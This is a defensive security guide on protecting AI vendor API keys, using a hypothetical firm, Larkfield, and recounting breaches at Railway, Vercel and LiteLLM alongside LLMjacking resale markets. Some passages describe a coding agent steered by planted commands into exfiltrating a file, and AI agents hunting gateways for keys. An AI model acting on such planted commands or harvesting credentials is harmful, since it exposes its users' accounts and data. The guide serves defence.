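The safety of Larkfield's vendor key depends mostly on how many readable copies exist and who can access them. The bandwidth limit that can delay theft of the model for days doesn't protect the key, because the key is a single line of text.

### Where a key can sit

| Place | Who can read the key | What leaves a log entry |
|---|---|---|
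| Source code | Everyone with access to the repository or a copy of it. If the repository is public, anyone | At best, someone copying the whole repository |
| Configuration file | Anyone who can read the machine's disk or its backups, and any program running under the same account | Usually nothing |
| Environment variable | The program, any program it starts, the machine's administrators and the hosting platform. Often also colleagues with access to the project | Sometimes a view of the stored value on the platform. Nothing inside the running program |
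| Secret store | Identities with permission for that key, and the program once it has fetched it | Every fetch, but not later reads from the program's memory |

Deleting a key from source code doesn't remove it from the repository, which keeps every earlier version, so the owner also has to cancel the key. Configuration files that hold keys (often named `.env`) are supposed to stay out of the repository, but a programmer who forgets to exclude one uploads it with everything else. Storing the key in an environment variable avoids both mistakes. However, a program normally passes its environment variables to any program it starts, so a tool that only converts scanned letters to text may receive the AI key too.

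If Larkfield's application runs on two machines that each fetch the key from the secret store once an hour, the store's log should show 48 reads a day, and a read from an engineer's account at night would stand out. The log won't show a thief who takes over one of the two machines and copies the key from memory.

The application also has to prove its identity to the store. If it uses a password in a configuration file, Larkfield has only swapped one stored secret for another. The workload identities described below solve this problem.

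Some teams set their secret store to copy keys to a hosting platform automatically, but the store's log can't record who reads those copies. Doppler, which sells a secret store, tells customers who are recreating such a connection to the hosting platform Vercel to delete the old copies there first. Otherwise, the old copies stay on Vercel in their less protected form.

### How many keys end up on GitHub

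GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted 28.65 million new secrets in public commits (saved changes to code) on the code-sharing site GitHub during 2025, 34% more than the year before. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81%.

GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits from reporting large numbers. Its software scans public commits with one kind of detector that recognises the format of a particular service's keys, and another that looks for strings the code appears to use as secrets. In 2025 the company added 105 detectors of the first kind, many of them for AI services. Some keys that it would have counted as generic in 2024 were therefore counted as AI keys in 2025, so the 81% probably overstates the growth. The total for AI may still be too low, because GitGuardian can't identify the purpose of about 42% of the generic secrets.

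Public commits grew by 43% in the same year, faster than the secrets in them, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. Programmers leaked more keys in 2025 because they published more code, much of it written with AI. Over the year, 3.2% of commits made with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code leaked a secret, about twice the average, but by December the rate had dropped to roughly that of human programmers.

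GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI tools to databases and other services, but confirmed only 2,117 of them (8.8%) as valid. It partly blames popular setup guides that tell users to paste an API key straight into the file, which exposes the key if the developer then publishes the folder.

Leaked keys can remain usable for years. Of the secrets from 2022 that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Private repositories are also risky, as they are about six times as likely as public ones to contain a secret. In addition, 28% of the incidents GitGuardian recorded began outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira.

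GitGuardian examined 6,943 software development machines infected with the Shai-Hulud 2 malware, 59% of them build servers, and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. So an engineer at Larkfield who deletes her `.env` file may still have the key in her command history and her editor's cache.

GitHub blocks some uploads that contain a recognisable key, but this protection is slow to cover new services. GitGuardian found 113,000 keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer, in 2025. Larkfield should therefore run its own scan before code leaves an engineer's machine, and check that the scanner recognises its vendor's key format.

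### The Railway breach

Railway hosts applications for customers and stores their environment variables in encrypted form. In October 2026 an intruder got hold of the means to decrypt them. Railway's incident report, as relayed by iTnews and TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*, gives this sequence:

1. On the morning of 20 October, the intruder exploited a previously unknown flaw in the servers that build customers' programs. Several customers' builds share one virtual machine there, and the flaw exposed files outside the intruder's own build. One of those files held a credential belonging to the build server.
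2. Railway had intended this credential only for tasks such as uploading container images. Several systems rejected it, but Temporal, an internal system for managing tasks, accepted it. There the intruder found the stored histories of 353 builds and a copy of Railway's source code.
3. The code revealed a mistake in how the deployment system matched programs to identities. The intruder used it to obtain temporary cloud credentials.
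4. With those credentials, the intruder reached a machine that held the credential for decrypting customers' variables.
5. The intruder searched the database for variables whose names matched AI providers' keys, and favoured customers with many variables.

Railway shut the intruder out on 21 October, about 26 hours after the attack began. It estimates that the intruder decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. The number of customers who lost a key may be much smaller. The intruder also took tokens for accounts that 1,852 users had linked to Railway. According to Inc. Russia, Railway found no evidence that anyone had downloaded customers' code repositories or opened their databases.

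Attackers used the stolen keys to run up an estimated $740,000 in unauthorised AI charges. Amazon and Google began refunding customers, OpenAI was reviewing claims one by one, and OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, kept to its no-refund terms. Railway promised to cover any of these charges that the providers didn't refund.

Encryption failed here for the same reason it fails to protect Larkfield's model from a stolen identity with decrypt permission. A hosting platform has to decrypt a variable before it can start the program that needs it, so some machine on the platform can always decrypt it. An intruder who reaches that machine can read the variables of every customer it serves.

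In a guide published before the breach, Railway told customers they could manage secrets on its platform "without the need for a separate secrets manager". It recommended its built-in variables for customers who didn't need automatic key replacement or short-lived credentials. It also described sealed variables, whose values no one can read back through the dashboard or the API. Railway still delivers sealed values to the running program, so sealing may not stop an intruder who can decrypt them the way the platform does. Press accounts don't report whether the intruder in this breach decrypted any sealed values.

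If Larkfield's application had run on Railway and fetched its AI key from a secret store elsewhere, it would have needed a password for the store, unless Railway could prove the application's identity. That password would have been a Railway variable, so the intruder could have taken it. But a search for AI providers' names might have missed the password, the store would have logged its use, and Larkfield could have blocked it without changing the AI key. An outside store therefore gives some protection in such a breach, though much less than if the platform held no password.

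UA.News' *Railway urges users to rotate secret keys after cyberattack*, which relays TechCrunch, reports that Railway asked all its customers to replace their keys while it suspended deployments. Customers could cancel a key at once but might have had to wait for deployments to resume before giving their application a new one.

### Sensitive variables at Vercel

Vercel had suffered a similar breach in April 2026, with a smaller loss. The attack began at Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool a Vercel employee used. According to Trend Micro, malware had infected Context.ai about two months before Vercel disclosed the incident. Vercel (2026) says the attacker used the tool's access to take over the employee's Google account and then their Vercel account. From there the attacker got into Vercel's internal systems and decrypted customers' variables.

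Vercel encrypted all customers' variables at rest, according to a statement by its chief executive quoted by SANS. Anyone with access to a project could still read its ordinary variables after they were saved. If a variable was marked "sensitive", the program could use it but nobody could display it again. Vercel reports that the attacker decrypted variables that customers had not marked as sensitive, and it advised customers to replace those first.

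This is good evidence for marking every key as sensitive, although it doesn't show that doing so would protect the keys in a deeper intrusion. The Vercel attacker started from an employee's account, where the write-only rule applies. The Railway intruder obtained a credential for decrypting variables, and a comparable credential at Vercel might have decrypted the sensitive ones too.

A customer also has to apply the marking correctly. Vercel now calls ordinary variables Config and sensitive ones Secret. A team could previously require every variable in its live applications to be sensitive, but Vercel has replaced that policy with a choice for each variable, according to its *Config and Secret environment variables*. A new optional policy requires a secret in the live application to differ from the one used in testing, so that a key stolen from a test version doesn't work in the live one.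 If someone saves a key as Config by mistake, Vercel tells customers to delete the variable and create it again as Secret. Larkfield should also replace the key at the same time, since colleagues may already have read the old one.

Vercel found more compromised accounts by reviewing its logs of environment variable reads. It also warned that deleting a project does not stop a stolen key from working at the service that issued it.

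### React2Keys and attackers on the server

Attackers can also break into the application and take whatever keys it uses. For example, React2Shell, a flaw in the widely used web technology React Server Components, lets attackers run commands on a server without logging in. Patches have been available since December 2025, but many website owners haven't installed them.

Between 9 and 19 November 2026, an attacker used the flaw to steal more than 50,000 credentials from about 19,000 servers, according to the security firm CloudSEK, which named the campaign React2Keys. The server count comes from the attacker's own list (Mint, *Hackers steal over 50,000 AI, cloud, access keys in 10 days*, 2026). CloudSEK also recovered the attacker's tools and a log of stolen data.

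The attacker checked six public records of new website certificates every three minutes, and so found new sites within minutes of their launch. If a site was vulnerable, the attacker's software copied the site's keys and passwords and tested whether they worked. TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* reports that 2,989 of the stolen credentials, or about 5.5%, were for AI services, compared with 7,777 for cloud services and 7,778 for databases. The attacker kept AI keys even when they had no credit left, in case the owner topped up the account. The attacker also used stolen AI and cloud accounts to find more victims.

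AI keys were the largest category of stolen credentials in an earlier campaign that exploited the same flaw. That attacker's storage contained more than 30,000 different `.env` filenames from eleven days in April, according to iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* (2026). Both sets of findings come from files that attackers left exposed or researchers recovered, so they describe two careless operations and provide little evidence about more careful ones.

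A secret store protects less against this kind of attack than against a leaked repository, because the attacker can use the application's own access to the store. The React2Keys attacker went from some servers into the victims' secret stores. If Larkfield's application can read the whole store, one unpatched web server exposes every secret the company has, whereas restricting the application to the translation key limits the loss to that key.

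Installing the patch doesn't cancel stolen keys. Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants* (2026) reports that the attacker also left a login key on the servers to get back in later. A victim therefore has to remove that login key before replacing the stolen keys, or the attacker can collect the new ones.

### Exchanging an identity for a short-lived credential

A program with a workload identity can call a service without a stored key. Suppose that Larkfield's vendor accepts identity tokens from Larkfield's cloud. Larkfield first registers a trust rule with the vendor: accept tokens signed by this cloud, but only if they name the claims application. The exchange then works like this:

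1. The application asks the cloud's metadata service for an identity token. This service answers only requests from inside the machine. It needs no password, because the cloud started the machine and knows which identity belongs to it.
2. The cloud returns a signed token that names the application, the vendor it is meant for and the time it expires.
3. The application sends the token to the vendor.
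4. The vendor checks the signature with the cloud's public key, and compares the name, intended recipient and expiry time with the trust rule.
5. If everything matches, the vendor returns an access credential that works for a limited time, such as an hour.
6. The application attaches this credential to its requests for translations and repeats the exchange before it expires.

The token has to name its intended recipient. Otherwise, another company that received it could send it to the vendor and pose as Larkfield.

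There is now no long-lived key to commit to a repository or steal from a hosting platform's database. The access credential can still be read from the application's memory, but it soon expires. If Larkfield replaced an ordinary key every 90 days, a thief who stole it at a random moment could use it for 45 days on average, unless someone noticed. With a one-hour credential, the average would be 30 minutes. Even that can be costly. Google's researchers have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, or over $4,000 an hour.

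An attacker who stays on the machine can keep requesting new tokens. According to Xakep's *Проблема React2Shell используется для автоматической кражи учетных данных* (2026), Cisco's security researchers described a React2Shell campaign that broke into 766 servers in 24 hours and collected environment variables, as well as credentials from the metadata services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The researchers recommend turning on IMDSv2, a version of Amazon's metadata service that requires a program to open a session before requesting credentials. This defeats some attacks that trick a server into forwarding a request, but it can't stop someone who can run commands on the server, so Larkfield would have to shut that attacker out of the machine.

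A mistake in the trust rule can be worse than a leaked key. If the rule accepted every token signed by the cloud provider, any other customer of that provider could call the vendor at Larkfield's expense. The Railway intruder got temporary cloud credentials through a faulty link between programs and identities. Larkfield should name one application in each rule, then try the exchange from a different application to confirm that the vendor refuses it.

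Short-lived credentials can also keep working after someone tries to revoke them. After the breach, Railway warned customers that disabling a Google Cloud key blocks new logins, but tokens already issued can work for up to another hour (menow.fr, *Railway : vos clés AWS et Google Cloud nécessitent aussi des vérifications*). Disabling the whole service account cuts off access faster but stops every legitimate program that uses the account.

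### Where a key is still necessary

Amazon, Google and Microsoft accept their own workload identities for the models they host. Companies that sell access to their models directly have traditionally used API keys. Whether a vendor also accepts identity tokens can change with a product update or depend on the customer's contract, so Larkfield should check the vendor's current documentation before designing a system that depends on those tokens.

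| Situation | What the program uses | What long-lived secret remains |
|---|---|---|
| A model hosted by the same cloud as the program | Its workload identity | None, unless someone also creates an API key |
| A vendor that accepts tokens from the program's cloud | The exchange described above | None |
| A vendor that accepts only API keys | A key fetched from a secret store, using workload identity | One key in the store |
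| A host that can't give programs an identity | A key in a write-only variable | A copy of the key on the host |

The cloud providers also issue ordinary API keys for their model services, and these keys are convenient for a first test. Larkfield should prohibit them once its programs use identities, because a key from an engineer's experiment could stay valid long after everyone has forgotten it.

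If its vendor accepts only keys, Larkfield may be able to buy the same model through its cloud provider and use a workload identity there. It would have to check that the cloud provider offers the version it needs and acceptable terms for handling customers' letters. Changing supplier just to get rid of one key is probably too much trouble for a translation service that Larkfield already uses.

The secret store is the sensible fallback, with a spending cap at the vendor in case the key leaks anyway. To replace the key without an interruption, an administrator creates a second key at the vendor and saves it in the store. Within an hour, both application machines have fetched it. Once the vendor's usage records show no more requests with the old key, she cancels it. Any requests that still use the old key after that hour come from a copy outside the store, perhaps on an engineer's laptop or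 in the build system, or from a thief. After the breach, Railway warned its customers that replacing a key in only one place can break a program or leave the old key in use elsewhere.

### Keys in prompts and model logs

A program normally sends its API key in a request header, separate from the prompt, so the model never needs to see the key. The key can still reach the model by accident. A developer may paste an error message into a chat and include the header that caused the error. A coding assistant asked to fix a failed connection may open the `.env` file and send its contents to the vendor. An AI agent that can run commands might list the environment variables while debugging, and the output becomes part of its next prompt.

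Once a key is in a conversation, the program usually sends it again with every later message. The key can end up in the AI gateway's log, in the vendor's stored data and in any code the model writes. Larkfield's access list for the secret store doesn't control who can read these copies.

Hidden parts of a conversation can contain keys as well. Many models write reasoning before they answer. Some vendors return this reasoning to the customer's program only in encrypted form, and the program sends it back with the next request so the model can continue from it. A developer who publishes a log of the conversation might assume that nobody can read the encrypted reasoning.

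In August 2026 researchers reported a flaw that undermined this assumption at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to the OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data*, they could use weaker models to recover hidden reasoning, API keys and passwords from encrypted blocks, and public logs exposed thousands of private items this way. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary that doesn't explain the method, so it is weak evidence of how easy the attack was or whether it still works. A cautious deployer would remove encrypted reasoning from logs before publishing them, since the vendor can decrypt it and the deployer can't control how well the vendor guards it.

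Automatic redaction catches some mistakes. Vercel, for example, replaces secret values in its build logs, but generally only if they are at least 32 characters long. Larkfield's gateway should leave the authorisation header out of its logs entirely, which is more reliable than searching for keys afterwards.

Keeping keys where the model can't reach them is safer still. If Larkfield later builds an agent that looks up policies in a database, the agent should write its request without a password. A separate program should then check the request, add the credential and return only the result. Engineers can run coding assistants under an account that has no access to production keys. If a key appears in a prompt, Larkfield should replace the key, because deleting the conversation may leave copies in logs the company doesn't control.

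## Limiting what an API key can do

A thief can copy a key from the application's memory even if the key comes from a well-run secret store. Larkfield uses its vendor key only to translate letters, but unless someone restricts the key, it may give access to everything in the company's account with that vendor.

### Five limits

| Limit | What it prevents | What a thief can still do |
|---|---|---|
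| One key per application and environment | A key stolen from a test machine doesn't work in the live application's name, and Larkfield can cancel it without stopping the translations | Use the stolen key |
| Permitted models and operations | Calls to more expensive models, and access to stored files | Run the permitted model |
| Permitted source addresses | Use of the key from the thief's own computer | Send requests through a hijacked Larkfield machine |
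| Rate limit | Thousands of requests a minute | Send requests at the permitted rate all night |
| Spending cap | Charges above the cap | Spend up to the cap, which also stops the translations |

Vendors differ in which of these limits they offer, so Larkfield has to check its own vendor's documentation.

Limits on what a key can do are easy to overlook, because a key intended for generating text may also give access to a vendor's storage. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) describes a laboratory test by the security company Darktrace. The test assumed that an attacker had already taken over a developer's machine and found her Claude credentials. The researchers left commands for her coding agent in one storage feature of Anthropic's platform, and the agent uploaded a stolen 1-gigabyte file through another storage feature.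 All the traffic went to the address the agent normally uses. A standard API key gave access to the feature that held the commands, but credentials issued through OAuth, a login-based system, did not. Darktrace had not seen criminals use the technique.

Cloudflare investigated the theft of a token that had no address restriction or rate limit. The attackers got it from a compromised build system and used it to make about 400 requests for database copies within an hour, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. Cloudflare didn't confirm whether they received any data. An address restriction would have blocked requests from the attackers' own machines, but not from the build system.

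A rate limit has to allow for the busiest minute of the day, so over a full day it permits far more than normal use. Suppose Larkfield translates 300 letters a day, with a peak of ten a minute. A limit of 15 requests a minute would let someone with a stolen key make 21,600 requests a day, 72 times the normal number. Those requests could also be much longer than a claims letter, so if the vendor can limit tokens per minute as well as requests, Larkfield should set both.

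### Caps that stop requests and alerts that don't

A spending cap makes the vendor refuse further requests once charges reach a set amount. A spending alert only sends a message, and the requests continue until someone acts on it. Vendors may use "budget" for either, and the large cloud providers' budget tools have traditionally been alerts.

One Google Cloud customer claimed on Reddit that charges from a stolen key had reached $82,314.44 in two days, compared with a usual bill of $180 a month. Tech Newsday's *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access* (2026) relays the claim, which nobody appears to have verified. At that average rate, a $500 cap would have stopped the requests after about 17 minutes. An email alert sent then would have helped only if someone had read it promptly.

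Larkfield can use a spare key to test whether its spending limit blocks requests or only sends an alert. An engineer sets the limit to $1 and sends cheap requests until the vendor refuses them or the charges reach $3. If the vendor is still answering at $3, either the limit is only an alert or the vendor adds up charges too slowly to enforce it promptly. A slow count matters more when a key is stolen, because the thief can spend a lot before the limit takes effect.

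A spending cap also lets an attacker interrupt the service by using up the money. A thief who exhausts a monthly cap on the second of the month could stop translations until the next month, unless someone raises the cap. A daily cap limits the interruption to a day.

### How public map keys became Gemini keys

A key's limits can also loosen without anyone changing the key. For years Google told developers to put certain API keys in their web pages, for instance to display a map. Google said these keys, which identified a project for billing, were not secret. Google's Gemini models accept the same kind of key.

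Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* what this could do to a company like Larkfield. Suppose Larkfield's website has a map of approved garages, with the map key in the page's code. Three years later, a developer enables Gemini in the same Google Cloud project and uploads some claims letters. The map key now works for Gemini too, and Google sends no warning. Anyone who views the page's code can copy the key, read the letters and run models at Larkfield's expense. New keys had the same weakness because, by default, they worked with every service enabled in their project.

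Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding leaked keys. The company searched a public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 working keys that could reach Gemini. Some belonged to large financial institutions and security companies. One of Google's own keys had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before Gemini existed. The count covers only one archive, so the total was probably higher. The security firm Quokka separately found more than 35,000 different Google keys in 250,000 Android apps, but Tech Newsday doesn't report how many of those could reach Gemini.

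Truffle reported the problem on 21 November 2025. Google replied that the behaviour was intended, then reclassified it as a bug after Truffle showed the company its own exposed keys. By 12 December, Google had begun blocking the exposed keys from Gemini. Its published plans included limiting new keys created in AI Studio, its tool for Gemini developers, to Gemini by default. It also planned to block keys it found had leaked and notify their owners. When the disclosure period ended in February 2026, Leon had not seen a finished fix for the underlying cause.

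A company with Google keys should list the services each key may use and replace any public key that can reach Gemini, starting with the oldest. Larkfield should also keep its AI experiments and its website in separate projects, so that enabling a service for an experiment can't change what the map key can do.

### What an AI gateway adds

An AI gateway can enforce limits that a vendor doesn't offer. If Larkfield put one in front of its translation vendor, a request would go through these steps:

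1. The application sends the letter to the gateway with an internal key, which works only there.
2. The gateway checks that the internal key is valid, may use the requested model and has money left in its budget.
3. The gateway replaces the internal key with the vendor's key and forwards the request.
4. When the translation comes back, the gateway adds its cost to the internal key's total and passes the text to the application.

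With internal keys, the application never holds the vendor key. The benefit grows with the number of people who need access. JetStream's *AI Advisory* describes an employee who had stored keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock on a desktop computer, including some that a whole team shared. The employee's company replaced every AI key that its developers and agents used, which took a lot of working time and disrupted live applications. If it had used internal keys, it could have cancelled that employee's keys and left everyone else's alone. JetStream sells this arrangement, but its argument is sound.

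A fault in the gateway's software can make its limits fail. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, calculates costs from a list of model prices. According to LiteLLM, a faulty entry in that list in January 2026 left some users without cost tracking for newer models, although their requests still went through. A budget based on those costs could have counted the requests as free. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* reports that a LiteLLM update stopped the company from charging its own customers for six and a half days, while its model providers continued to charge it. FutureSearch had alerts for runaway spending but none for spending that fell to zero.

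The greater risk is that the gateway holds all the vendor keys. The Hacker News (2026) notes that an attacker who takes over a LiteLLM server gets every vendor key stored there, the secrets that decrypt them, and every prompt and response that passes through.

### LiteLLM's poisoned releases

In March 2026, attackers put malware into LiteLLM itself. On 19 March, the criminal group TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws, and LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy automatically. According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack*, this gave the attackers the tokens that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. On 24 March, they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM there.

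Attackers probably stole the tokens through a malicious version of Trivy, but this is unproven. LiteLLM's *Security Update* names Trivy as the suspected origin. However, Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that all the sampled build logs show a clean version, so the malicious one may have run elsewhere, such as on a developer's computer. The build job that installed Trivy had access to more than 230 secrets, including keys for dozens of AI services.

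The malware in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway module. In version 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if nobody used LiteLLM. A mistake in that version helped expose the malware. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware started a new copy of Python, which started the malware again, until an engineer's computer ran out of memory and he looked for the cause.

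Hudson Rock, a firm that tracks stolen credentials, says the malicious LiteLLM versions were available for roughly 40 minutes. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* puts the period at 10:39 to about 11:25 UTC. In August, Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data. It contained 433,909 files, and the firm linked 118,829 records from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. Attackers may not have used the credentials against every exposed organisation, but many keys still worked. One large American technology company told the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that it had replaced all of its credentials. He tried the stolen ones, as the company's rules for researchers allowed, and almost all of them worked.

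The March attack is weaker evidence against gateways than it seems. The records that Hudson Rock traced came from build machines that had installed the package, and a company could lose its keys this way without running a gateway. Companies that ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image used fixed versions of its components.

The container image gave no such protection in October. On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release system published a malicious version, 1.107.0, both on PyPI and as container images. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the project's investigation:

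- On 27 May, someone committed the administrator key for an experimental LiteLLM service to a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled this one.
- On 10 October, an attacker used it to get into the service and take a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. The token gave access to every repository.
- The attacker then stole similar tokens from two engineers. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed its release rule so that any two engineers could publish a version. The attacker used one token to start the release and another to approve it.

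PyPI recorded about 49,000 downloads before it withdrew the package. The malware searched the gateway's database for the stored vendor keys that the gateway was supposed to protect. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which AI models could be used with stolen Amazon credentials.

Checking signatures wouldn't have caught the malicious version, because LiteLLM's release system had signed it. The project later switched to signing without a stored key, but its release system could still sign a malicious version.

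A company that waited a week before installing new releases would have avoided the two compromised LiteLLM versions in March and the one in October. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the October version was available for less than two hours on PyPI and just over two and a half hours as a container image.

### Flaws in the gateway itself

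Delaying an update is risky when it fixes a security flaw, and LiteLLM had several such flaws in 2026. Wiz's September analysis, summarised in Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026), describes a login bypass and a way to run code on the server. The Hacker News reports that Obsidian Security found three flaws that an attacker could combine. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* covers two more that Check Point reported, one of which is in the table.

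| Found by | What the attacker needed | What the attacker could get | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz | No account | Internal tools connected to the gateway and configured for open access, but not administrator rights | 1.84.0 |
| Wiz | An administrator's key | Full control of the gateway's container | 1.82.0 |
| Obsidian | An ordinary account with few permissions | Administrator rights and control of the server | 1.83.14 |
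| Check Point | Any account | Vendor keys, which the gateway sent to the attacker's server | 1.83.9 |

The Obsidian and Check Point flaws undermine the main reason for having a gateway, which is to limit what the holder of an internal key can do. On an unpatched server, the holder could use that key to access the vendor keys.

An attacker can't combine the two flaws Wiz found, because the login bypass doesn't provide the administrator key that the other flaw requires. But LiteLLM's standard setup used `sk-1234` as the administrator key, and the instructions repeated it throughout. Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet in February 2026 and found that 294 (9.6%) accepted this key, including 191 that didn't require a key at all. If a gateway accepted the key and ran a version older than 1.82.0, anyone could take over its container with one request.

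Wiz first saw attackers use the login bypass on 7 July, ten weeks after the patch, so an owner who waited a week to install it would still have been safe. Waiting a week won't always be safe, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw is. LiteLLM plans to send fixes for the most severe flaws to organisations through a private channel before publishing them. Larkfield should wait a week before installing ordinary releases, but install urgent security fixes as soon as it has tested them.

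An intruder may also want something other than the keys. Darktrace's *When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface* (2026) describes a compromised gateway that was connected to Amazon Bedrock and later communicated with cryptocurrency-mining systems. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) reports that the server, named "LiteLLM-Proxy", had its own cloud identity with access to Bedrock, so an intruder might have been able to run models there without finding a key.

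### AI agents that hunt for gateways

In November 2026, Amazon reported that attackers were using AI agents to find gateways and take their keys. The agents ran on Artex, an open-source program for testing computer security. The report, by Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, is based on decoy servers that posed as AI model services between 3 October and 5 November. The agents used the decoys as their own models, so Amazon received their instructions, notes and recorded results in the requests.

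According to the records, the operation largely funded itself. Agents looked for exposed AI applications, extracted the vendor keys, tested them and put the working ones in a shared pool, which paid for the models that ran the search. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) adds that the agents graded possible keys as level 1, working keys as level 2, and keys that gave access to readable data or a balance to spend as level 3. They treated a key as less valuable once it had been public for more than 30 days.

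Amazon couldn't verify every outcome in these records, and Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* points out that the attackers didn't necessarily breach all of the hundreds of targets listed. The agents' notes are the attackers' own account, written by language models that can make mistakes, so they are better evidence of what the agents looked for than of how much they stole.

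Most of the methods were simple. The agents tried default passwords, including LiteLLM's default administrator key, and looked for management pages without a login and installations that nobody had finished setting up. They also used known flaws in other AI tools. Digital Matters reports that one of these flaws, a login bypass in a family of gateways related to One API, had no named fix in mid-November. Owners could protect these gateways only by keeping strangers from reaching them.

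### Settings for Larkfield

Larkfield has one application that calls one vendor for one task. A gateway would add a server to patch and a second place from which someone could steal the key, in return for limits that the vendor may already offer. Larkfield should therefore call the vendor directly, with two separate keys:

| Setting at the vendor | Live application | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The translation model, by exact name | The same |
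| Operations | Text generation only | The same |
| Source address | The live application's outgoing address | The test machine's outgoing address |
| Rate limit | 15 requests a minute | 5 requests a minute |
| Spending alert | $20 a day | $10 a month |
| Spending cap | $30 a day | $20 a month |

The translations normally cost $12 a day, so the live cap leaves room for a busy day. If the application reaches the cap, letters can wait or go to a human translator while an administrator checks the usage records. She should raise the cap only after she has found the cause. If the vendor doesn't offer a real cap but sells prepaid credit, Larkfield can keep a small balance and turn off automatic top-ups.

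Cloud machines often change their public addresses when they restart, so Larkfield has to send the application's traffic through one fixed address before restricting the key to that address. It should then try the key from an engineer's home connection and confirm that the vendor refuses it.

The choice changes if Larkfield later has ten teams using four vendors. Dozens of people would need keys, and the company would have to set the same limits in four different systems. A gateway is then probably worth the risk, provided someone has time to maintain it. Larkfield would need to do the following:

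- **Restrict access.** Keep the gateway on the private network, and let only administrators' machines reach its management pages.
- **Replace the default administrator key** before the first start, keep the new one in the secret store, and never give it to an application.
- Give each application its own internal key with named models and a budget.
- Set a cap at each vendor as well. A thief who copies a vendor key out of the gateway can call the vendor directly, and the gateway's budgets don't apply to those calls. If the vendor accepts the key only from the gateway's address, the thief would also have to control the gateway or another machine that uses its address.
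- Let the gateway's cloud identity call the models it needs and nothing else, and block outgoing connections except to the vendors and the few internal services it depends on. This would make it harder for an attacker to use a flaw like Check Point's to send keys to a server of his own.
- Install fixed versions, and keep vendor keys off the machines that build software.
- Check what the gateway logs. In March 2026, LiteLLM fixed a bug that could write API keys in plain text to its spending logs.

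Larkfield could still send some calls directly to vendors instead of through the gateway. If one application sends medical reports to a vendor, a separate key and a direct connection would prevent an intruder on the gateway from accessing those reports. Direct calls are also better wherever the application can use a workload identity, because there would be no vendor key for the gateway to hide.

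## Detecting a stolen API key and responding

A vendor bills a thief's requests to the key's owner like any others, so a theft causes no error message at Larkfield, and the first sign may be the invoice. Unit 42 points out that vendors bill periodically, so a thief can use a huge number of tokens before the owner finds out.

### From theft to resale

The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024, after it found intruders using stolen Amazon credentials to look for AI models they could run. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024), the intruders' script checked only what keys for several AI services could do and how much quota they had, without asking a model a real question. The script also worked with a reverse proxy, a server that forwards buyers' requests using a stolen key without revealing the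 key to them.

In 2024 Sysdig only suspected that the intruders meant to resell access. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026), a post on Sysdig's blog, describes a marketplace that sold such access over Telegram and Discord. By November 2026, Google and Mandiant had found criminals specialising. One group breaks into companies, and another runs what Google calls an LLM mixer, a service that pools stolen keys and sells subscriptions to the models they give access to. Help Net Security reports that a mixer named Jet Night charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250. Jet Night told its customers about several outages, which probably occurred because victims had discovered the thefts and revoked their keys.

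Some sellers promise a free replacement if the vendor blocks an account, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report and lists discounts of up to 97%. These sellers need a steady supply of stolen accounts. Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group told journalists in Warsaw that company accounts are worth the most and that criminals pay little for a private person's AI account, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. Average prices for AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled during 2026.

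### Two keys that Wiz traced

In autumn 2026, Wiz tracked two companies' keys after a breach at a platform that stored them. Infobae reports that the first unauthorised request in both cases came within 30 minutes of the theft. It was a single request from a home internet address, and the sender tried several organisations' keys at the same time. The same version of the same program had examined both keys.

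| | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|
| First test | Within 30 minutes | Within 30 minutes |
| Before mass use | 14 to 120 calls a day, probably to check that the key still worked | No daily count published |
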